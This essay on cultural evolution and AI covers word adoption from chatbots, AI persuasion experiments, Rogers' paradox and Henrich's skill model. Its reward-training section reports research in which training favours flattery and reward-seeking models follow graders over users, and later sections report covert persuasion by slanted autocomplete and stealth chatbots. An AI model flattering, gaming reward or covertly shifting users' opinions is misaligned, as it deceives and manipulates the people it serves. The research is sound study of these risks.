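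If the ten bakers copied their cheaper rivals, a theorist could count their bakeries as the same ones with new habits, which makes the change transformation, or as cultural descendants of the rivals, which makes it selection. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) takes the second approach. In its model of how communities manage a resource, agents who imitate someone count as that person's descendants, and the calculation separates selection between groups from selection between individuals. This is reasonable in a model, where the computer can record who imitated whom, but nobody has such a record for a committee that combined a football rule, some complaints and a sense of fairness. Relatedly, Lewens finds that in culture it's often hard to separate how many descendants something has from how closely they resemble it.

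The phrase "choice is selection" is informative when people pick from existing versions and somebody can observe what they reject, as when a customer chooses between two chatbots. When people invent the option they choose, the phrase only redescribes the decision.

Even a well-known case of apparently blind selection may involve considerable judgment. Tukanoan people in the Amazon turn poisonous manioc tubers into bread by a long process that includes a two-day wait before cooking. Largely through Henrich's work, the case became a symbol of useful knowledge that accumulates without anyone understanding it. Lewens argues that blind imitation alone cannot explain how the method arose, and that people's intelligent learning and general liking for fermented food are also part of the explanation.

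Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, thinks some version of the Darwinian claim is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists would have to change their methods much if it were. That seems right for the running league, where the committee's minutes would explain more than an estimate of each rule's fitness.

### Large models as cultural technologies

Someone who explains culture by decisions and power will want to know who controls AI and what they use it for. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should stop thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. A rise in the price of flour lets a baker respond to a bad harvest she hasn't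 heard about, and a chatbot lets her draw on the written experience of thousands of other bakers.

Cosma Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between minds. By this definition, a language model is a new way to retrieve information. Comparing language models to print and bureaucracy also draws attention to institutions, since the effects of print depended on publishers and censors as well as the press, and bureaucrats apply categories that somebody chose. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", whose earlier shocks gave rise to the modern social sciences.

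The comparison with retrieval is the weakest part of the view, because a library does not write new books or carry out tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) keep the idea of a cultural technology (Evans was also an author of the 2025 article) but add that models now act within the culture they describe. Researchers can use a model as a mirror, to measure the associations in a society's writing, and the same model serves as an engine when people build chatbots and agents on it. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this makes culture harder to forecast, because the models used to measure it have started to change it. Something can be both a technology and an actor, like a tax office, which is a social technology that also sends people bills.

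### Developers' choices and models' values

A developer's first large decision is what text to train on, including how much to take from each language and what to filter out. The next is whose judgment to use in later training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. Developers can also write principles down. In a method Anthropic introduced the same year, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and a model then does much of the raters' work by judging which of two answers fits the principles better. Through these decisions, a few hundred people can affect the answers that a very large number of users receive.

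*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from long-running values surveys with the answers of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries. The models could therefore express other values to some extent, but most users would not think to ask them to.

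This study doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the result. It could have come from the large share of English in the training text. Comparing developers gives better evidence. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models from several regions describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed in which figures they described favourably, even in the same language, and the same model often gave different assessments in English and Chinese. The differences between developers fit the view that their decisions matter, but companies in different countries also work under different laws and may have different text available.

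Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact positions are out of date. A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives when someone asks whether to move her elderly mother into a care home.

### What a feed rewards

Many platforms rank posts based on both how users respond and how much weight the company gives each kind of response. Their ranking systems predict how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, multiply each probability by its weight and add up the results. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, the weight was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Counting only these two responses, a pleasant post that 20% of users would like and 0.5% would reply to scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.17. An annoying post that only 5% would like but 2% would reply to scores about 0.30, so it ranks higher. With equal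 weights, the pleasant post would score much higher than the annoying one.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ranking of posts in a feed affects attitudes. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, while comparison groups saw as many as usual.

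Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made the ratings a little over 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the American population. Because participants were assigned to feeds at random, the experiment is good evidence that ranking affects attitudes. Ten days is too short to tell whether the effect would grow, level off or wear off over years of use.

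### Reward training as selection

Selection and deliberate decisions work together in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses people's ratings or automatic checks as rewards.

Suppose that a model flatters the user in a share *p* of its answers, and that flattering answers earn a reward of 0.7 while others earn 0.6. The average reward is then 0.6 + 0.1*p*, which flattering answers exceed by 0.1(1 − *p*). In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies an answer's probability by 1 plus a step size *η* times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The new share is:

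*p*′ = *p* + 0.1*ηp*(1 − *p*)

With *η* = 0.5, flattery rises from 20% to 20.8% in the first round and passes 50% after about 28 rounds. The equation is the same as the one for lemon soup without conformity, with 0.1*η* as the payoff advantage. The change in each round equals *η* times the covariance between flattery and reward, so it corresponds to the selection part of Price's equation.

This case avoids two of the sceptics' objections. The explanation isn't circular, because anyone with access to the training records can measure the reward separately from how common the behaviour becomes. Sober's question about where the advantage comes from also has an answer, because somebody chose the raters or wrote the scoring program.

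Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a much fuller framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several ways of training models. They aim to identify the pressures behind harmful traits so that developers can remove those pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

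If a model trains on a hundred different tasks, a trick that works on only one earns reward a hundredth of the time, while a habit of working out what the scorer wants can earn it on every task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. The starting point matters too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, which suggests that decisions about earlier training can influence which behaviours are later strengthened by reward.

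Tests on real models have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reward training and taught each that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. One small replication is not conclusive, but it suggests that reward training does not always produce reward-seeking.

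Developers can also select for traits on purpose. OpenAI rewarded a model for truthfulness and other traits it considered beneficial, and found improvements on a range of tests. It did not publish its training data or tasks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own data and tasks and reproduced the main results on one open model, but got much weaker results on others. Rewarding honesty on one subject can change a model's answers on another because all its behaviours depend on the same network. This could not happen in a simple table of answers and probabilities.

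Reward training determines what a model tends to produce, and people then decide what to do with it. For example, an editor can delete a phrase that a model often produces, or a ministry can put it on a form that everyone has to fill in. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish the generation of a phrase from its selection, uptake and persistence, and argue that researchers must also allow for changes in language that would have happened without machines.

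## Whether people take up the words and opinions of AI systems

If officials have a language model draft their forms, the phrases it uses most will appear on every form for as long as they use it. Those phrases become part of people's own culture only if people pick them up and keep using them without the model. Similarly, a chatbot's argument for a policy matters to a society's politics only if users adopt the view, and the view spreads beyond those users only if they pass it on.

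### Listening for "delve"

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the verb "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. ChatGPT overused the word, but authors whose abstracts contain it may have pasted in ChatGPT's text rather than taken up the word themselves. People have to find their own words in unscripted conversation, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. The July 2026 version of the study, much larger than the first, covers 737,083 hours of talk.

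The researchers started with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between 2017 and April 2026 and dropped those without at least two speakers taking turns. They then removed episodes that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on the judgments of people who listened for hesitations, filler words and self-corrections. This left 824,634 episodes. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had several GPT models polish older texts and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" ranked first, and in one set of abstracts the odds of finding it were about 380 times as high after GPT-3.5 had edited them.

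A word can become more common for many reasons, so the researchers needed to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the word from a weighted average of other words:

expected use in month *t* = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + …

Here *y*₁(*t*) is how common the first comparison word is in that month, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A program chooses the weights that make the average follow "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The same weights then give the expected use of "delve" after the release, and the gap between expected and actual use is the estimated effect.

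This method works only if ChatGPT hasn't changed how often people use the comparison words. The researchers therefore chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They also left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start saying "delve" may say words like "explore" less often. As a check, they repeated the procedure for 100 comparison words, treating each as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured. None diverged from its stand-in as sharply as "delve" did. If ChatGPT's release had made no difference, "delve" would have had only about a 1% chance of diverging the most among the 101 words.

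The gap between actual and expected use of "delve" was as follows:

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months recorded, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The estimate of 44% has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts showed no rise, which makes sense if people who talk about science and technology see more AI-written text than people who talk about sports.

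Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly became less common. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed higher. The researchers found no comparable change when they tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, which suggests that ChatGPT had not simply picked up words that were already becoming fashionable.

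A smaller study found weaker evidence of the same change. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. AI-associated words became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms did not. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but people said it only a few dozen times in each period, so this could be chance. "Crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also use often, became less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. The synthetic control is much stronger evidence that it did, although it would understate or overstate the effect if ChatGPT had also changed how often people used the comparison words.

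### Mugs and cups

The podcasts cannot show how the speakers picked up the words. A presenter might have got "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with its help, or from an earlier guest. Yakura and colleagues tested the most direct route in an experiment with 496 people.

Participants played a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and they guessed which one. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs of synonyms, for example always "mug" and never "cup". After each guess, the participant described the right picture aloud. During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time.

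Participants spent the next three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, then described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative. When they had to choose between the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

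Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot can change which familiar word comes to mind, but it is weaker evidence of lasting change. The delay was only three minutes, and participants were still describing pictures for the same game, so some may have kept using words that had already worked. Everyone also knew both "mug" and "cup" beforehand, whereas a podcaster who starts saying "delve" may be using a word they had rarely said.

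The result is also relevant to the learning biases in dual inheritance theory. Payoff bias can't explain it, because choosing "mug" over "cup" brings no benefit, unlike choosing a good strategy for solving a puzzle. Deliberate imitation of an admired speaker can't explain much of it either, since almost nobody noticed the pattern. Simple exposure seems to be enough, and a chatbot can expose millions of people to the same word at once.

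### Why "delve" went out of fashion

By 2026 podcasters were saying "delve" less than expected. One explanation is that newer models had stopped overusing it. Yakura and colleagues found that the odds ratio for "delve" in edited abstracts fell from 380 with GPT-3.5 to about 100 with GPT-4 Turbo and 40 with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 it was 0.7, meaning that the model uses the word slightly less than people do. The other explanation is that people began to avoid "delve" after it became notorious as a sign of AI writing. Its use in the podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, when GPT-4o had just become free and the word was getting a lot of publicity, so the timing fits both explanations.

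The size of the fall favours avoidance as the explanation. If speech responds to a model's preference in proportion to the logarithm of the odds ratio, and a ratio of 380 raised use by 44%, then a ratio of 40 should have kept use about 25% above the expected level, and a ratio of 0.7 should have lowered it by only 2%. This is a crude calculation, but the actual falls of 11% to 35% are far larger. The strongest evidence comes from the general sample, where "delve" had risen by only 9%, so losing the source of the word could not by itself have brought use down to 35% below the expected level. But the expected level comes from a stand-in fitted to data from before 2023, which becomes less reliable with time, and the 95% interval for the 35% figure runs from 7% to 57% below.

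In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked monthly word use in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific preprints. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT and a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that many authors kept using language models but avoided or removed the words known as signs of ChatGPT.

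*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from the leading conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose tenfold and was still rising. Newer models may have dropped "delve" and kept "underscore", or researchers may have learned to distrust only "delve". People do sometimes edit AI text this selectively. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who revised a model's drafts to match their own style removed every "endeavor" but left many other AI-associated words alone. None of the texts in that study contained "delve".

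Word use in papers is a poor guide to word use in speech. "Showcase" became less common again in the conference papers but stayed common in podcasts, and "underscore" did the opposite. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the early models' signature words, so the persistence of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" in conversation may be the best evidence that people have adopted some of these words.

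Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at words for which the explanations predict different trends. Some words have presumably disappeared from newer models without being publicised as signs of AI. If people stop using those words, the change of model is responsible. Other words are notorious but still common in chatbots' answers, and a decline in people's use of them would suggest avoidance. A better test would be to repeat the picture game and tell half of the players, before the final descriptions, that one of the chatbot's words is a well-known sign of AI. If avoidance is the main cause, people reject a cultural variant because it came from AI, and developers would find it hard to spread any habit of speech that the public had learned to recognise.

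### Opinions from writing suggestions

People rarely care whether they say "mug" or "cup", but they often have reasons for their views on the death penalty. A group led by Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, has studied whether a writing assistant can change such views by suggesting how to continue a sentence.

In the group's first experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that argued for social media, some with one that argued against it, and some alone. The assistant's suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who spent several minutes on their posts also wrote heavily influenced ones, so haste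 doesn't explain the effect. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias.

The group published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, a model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and they could press a key to accept a suggestion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from another topic, in which the model completed "In my view" with a claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

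People who saw the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group. Even the roughly 30% of people who saw suggestions but accepted none moved towards the model's view. They chose not to accept any, so they may differ from the others in ways that matter, but the finding suggests that reading a suggestion while writing one's own argument can be enough to shift one's opinion.

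The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, but not in the control group. Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether they were told before or after writing. By contrast, people seem to have avoided "delve" once they knew where it came from. A slanted suggestion is harder to spot than a notorious word because it looks like a reasonable way to finish one's own sentence, and about three-quarters of the participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

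It is unclear why the opinions changed. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the model's arguments fresh in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible account in which suggestions draw writers' attention to certain ideas, which they then rework in their own tone and with their own experiences, but the study was not designed to establish causes. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they cannot show whether the change lasts.

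### Persuasion by conversation

Experiments on chatbots that openly argue for a position are larger, and some have followed people for months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions.

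Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). These included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Across the experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

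Speed seems to account for most of this advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

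These effects shrink greatly over time. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most.

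All these participants discussed a political topic assigned to them as part of a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

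The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The campaign was weak largely because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen any mention of it, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention.

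Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the campaign affected only the 60% who saw a mention, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. The comparison also favors the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many participants in the hidden campaign had seen their last mention days or weeks before measurement. But if 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments, the remaining effect would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the campaign's.

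This is reassuring about the risk of a company slipping one opinion into everyday chats, at least over eight weeks. It is less reassuring about writing assistants, whose suggestions appear when a person has already decided to write about the subject. It also doesn't cover unintended slants, which could affect a model's answers on every subject users raise.

### Whether the opinions travel further

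No study appears to show that people whose opinions an AI has changed go on to change other people's opinions. The closest is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and then discussed it with another person. A chatbot that always disagreed led 59% to change their stance, compared with 31% for a balanced one. In the second conversation, people whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the one that disagreed.

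So a conversation with a chatbot can affect how someone talks to the next person. But in the study by Song and colleagues, the next person was a research assistant whose script was to disagree at first and gradually move towards consensus, so the study could not measure whether participants persuaded anyone. The evidence on words also doesn't show whether people pass on the words they pick up from AI. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a well-connected source that always uses one word spreads it to people who never meet the source, but the simulation assumes that people copy one another.

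A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's opinion by *x* points, and that person's conversations move other people's opinions by a total of *mx* points. If those people have the same influence in turn, the total change is *x* + *mx* + *m*²*x* + …, which equals *x*/(1 − *m*) when *m* is less than 1. With the lasting effect of 1.9 points and an *m* of 0.2, the total is about 2.4 points, so about four fifths of the influence comes directly from the chatbot and would fade if people stopped using it. With an *m* of 0.8, the total is 9.5 points. If *m* were 1 or more, the opinion could keep spreading without the chatbot, as the chain letter does when each copy leads to more than one new copy.

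Researchers could estimate *m* by recruiting pairs of friends, having a chatbot try to persuade one friend in each pair, and asking the other for their opinion a month later.

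## Whether learning from AI helps knowledge accumulate

An idea from a chatbot can spread among friends without leaving any of them better informed. Knowledge grows only if some people discover new things and others learn them, and easy copying can discourage discovery. Two mathematical models that predate chatbots, one by the anthropologist Alan Rogers and one by Henrich, describe this problem, and researchers have recently added AI to both.

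### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population that can copy need not do better than one that can't, even though copying takes less effort than trial and error. Some scientists had argued that because natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average help people survive and reproduce. Rogers replied with a thought experiment about an animal called the "snerdwump". Some snerdwumps learn for themselves, which takes more effort, while others copy a member of the previous generation.

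The same argument applies to a fishing village. Each season the fish gather in one bay, and a boat that goes there makes a catch worth 1. Some crews search for the fish and always find them, but searching uses fuel and time worth 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Other crews avoid this expense by going wherever a randomly chosen boat ended up last season. But the fish have a 10% chance of moving to a new bay between seasons, and a crew in the wrong bay catches nothing.

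Let *p* be the share of crews that copy and *S* the chance that a copier finds the fish. A copier succeeds if the fish have stayed put, which has probability 0.9, and if the boat it copied was in the right bay. A searcher was certainly there, and another copier was there with probability *S*. So:

*S* = 0.9[(1 − *p*) + *pS*], which gives *S* = 0.9(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.9*p*)

When copiers are rare, *S* is close to 0.9, so copying works better than searching. When half the crews copy, *S* is 0.82. When 90% copy, it is only 0.47, because most copiers are then following other copiers and much of their information is several seasons old. Crews gain by switching to copying when *S* is above 0.7 and by switching back to searching when it is below. The village settles where *S* equals 0.7, with about 74% of crews copying. Searchers and copiers then both average 0.7, the same as if nobody copied. This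 result is known as Rogers' paradox.

Copying does raise the village's average catch for a while. When just under half the crews copy, the average is about 0.76, and a study done then would find that copying had helped. But each remaining searcher can still do better by copying, so the gain disappears as more of them switch. This happens even if the environment changes more slowly. If the fish moved only 1% of the time, about 98% of crews would copy and the average would still be 0.7. Making searching easier does help. If searching reduced a crew's catch by only 0.2, searchers and copiers would both end up averaging 0.8.

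Rogers concluded that if human culture helps, the reason must be something he had left out. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reports Boyd and Richerson's view that Rogers's result is not a paradox if copying only spares people the burden of learning for themselves. In their models, copying could help the population when it also improved what people learned for themselves.

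### Checking what one copies

People can escape the paradox by copying selectively. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied learners who copy first and investigate for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. In the village, such a crew goes to the bay it copied and searches if the nets come up empty. If every crew does this, they all find the fish every season, so a copied bay is right 90% of the time and a crew searches only in the remaining 10%. The average catch is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

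The habit would also spread if only a few crews started it. In a village stuck at an average of 0.7, a copied choice of bay is right 70% of the time, so the first crew to check what it copied would average 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Enquist and colleagues found that other strategies cannot displace critical learning unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly or copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

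Critical learners must also be able to tell with little effort whether a copied solution works. If checking took 0.27 off a crew's average, the average would fall back to 0.7. A crew can easily see that its net is empty, but someone who takes bad pension advice may not discover the mistake for thirty years.

### An AI that learns from the people it teaches

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the context of human–AI interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2026) adds an AI to Rogers' model. The simulation has 1,000 people, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the best behaviour changes. People who have the best behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving, compared with 85% for everyone else. Someone who investigates alone finds it about 63% of the time, after allowing for a penalty on investigating. People can also copy one another or ask the AI, neither of which carries a penalty. After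 each step the AI learns from the whole population, so its chance of being right equals the share of people who are right.

The average settled exactly where it would have been with no copying and no AI, even when Collins and colleagues made human demonstrators harder to learn from or less reliable than the AI. As in the village, an AI that learns only from people has no information that the fish have moved until some crew finds out. A more convenient AI attracts more users, which leaves fewer people investigating. An AI that summarised human knowledge better would probably have the same problem in the long run, because Rogers showed that his result holds however copiers choose whom to copy. His result requires only that copiers do better than individual learners when copying is rare and worse when nearly everyone copies.

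Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, the AI was unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. People relied on it far less, but the average did not change. We would expect this from the village, where searching and copying already work equally well, so a general rule for choosing between them adds no information. In another, people looked at the AI's answer before deciding whether to investigate for themselves. This raised the average, though by less when the world changed very fast. For the population as a whole, checking individual answers was more useful than knowing how reliable the AI was overall.

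Very rare updates to the AI's knowledge did harm, especially in a fast-changing world, but beyond a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference.

The results changed more when the AI could investigate the world directly. If it did so using few resources and usually succeeded, people's knowledge improved substantially even if they never checked its answers. If it investigated often and was frequently wrong, they ended up knowing less unless they checked. Many current systems fit this version better than the original one because they run code, search the web and train on tasks with automatic checks. Rogers' paradox therefore applies more strongly to a chatbot that only repeats what people have written than to an AI agent that runs experiments.

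People may also lose the ability to find things out for themselves. In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of succeeding alone by 10%, so seven uses more than halved it. When the AI was the only source to copy, even critical learners did worse than without this effect. When they could also learn from other people, though at a larger penalty, they gradually turned to human demonstrators and average performance stayed high. The 10% figure is assumed, not measured, and real users may not notice a slow loss of skill in time to change their habits. The simulation also gives everyone the same problem with a single right answer, and Collins and colleagues advise using it to develop intuitions rather than to guide policy.

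### Skill and the number of learners

Once a village has found where the fish are, it has nothing more to learn about their location until they move, but it can keep improving at many skills, such as making nets or designing boats. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how such skills improve or decay over generations.

Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount *a*, which is larger when the skill is harder to copy. But learners make different mistakes and try different things, so occasionally one surpasses the person they copied. The spread of their results is *b*. Henrich represents the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward unusually good results.

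The best of *N* results from this curve lies, on average, *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above its peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. The peak is *a* below the old master, so the difference between the new master and the old one is on average:

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Average skill changes by the same amount in each generation, because the average learner always ends up the same distance below the person everyone copied. Copying errors pull skill down, and the chance that somebody in a large, varied group does better than the master pushes it up. Skill grows only if *N* is above a threshold that depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*:

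| | *a* | *b* | Learners needed for growth | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 1 | 616 | +0.49 |
| Results vary less | 7 | 0.8 | 3,540 | −1.01 |
| Results vary less and copying is more accurate | 5.6 | 0.8 | 616 | +0.39 |

A 20% fall in variety raises the threshold almost sixfold, because the number of learners enters only through its logarithm. Cutting the copying loss by 20% as well brings the threshold back to 616, but skill then grows 20% more slowly than before the two changes.

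### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. They used about 24 kinds, while Aboriginal Australians across the Bass Strait used nearly all of these and hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards.

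Henrich argued that isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. That number fell below the threshold needed to maintain complex skills, which have a high ratio of *a* to *b*, so those skills decayed. It stayed above the threshold for simple skills, which would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved a little over the same period. He doubted that a cold, wet climate could account for the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn robes. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

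Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best person available. They found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and in six of them population size made no difference.

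Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction of the time, the change per generation is multiplied by that fraction, but the threshold stays the same. This is a fair answer, although the equation also implies that children match their parents' skill on average, while people who copy the best person typically fall short of that person's skill. They add that a census is a poor measure of *N* for groups that exchange ideas with their neighbours, and that larger or better connected groups built up more skill in several laboratory experiments. They left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, and on that evidence the critics have the better case. The model remains a plausible account of how numbers and variety can affect skill, but there is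 no well-established example of a society losing complex skills for this reason.

### AI as a complement or a substitute

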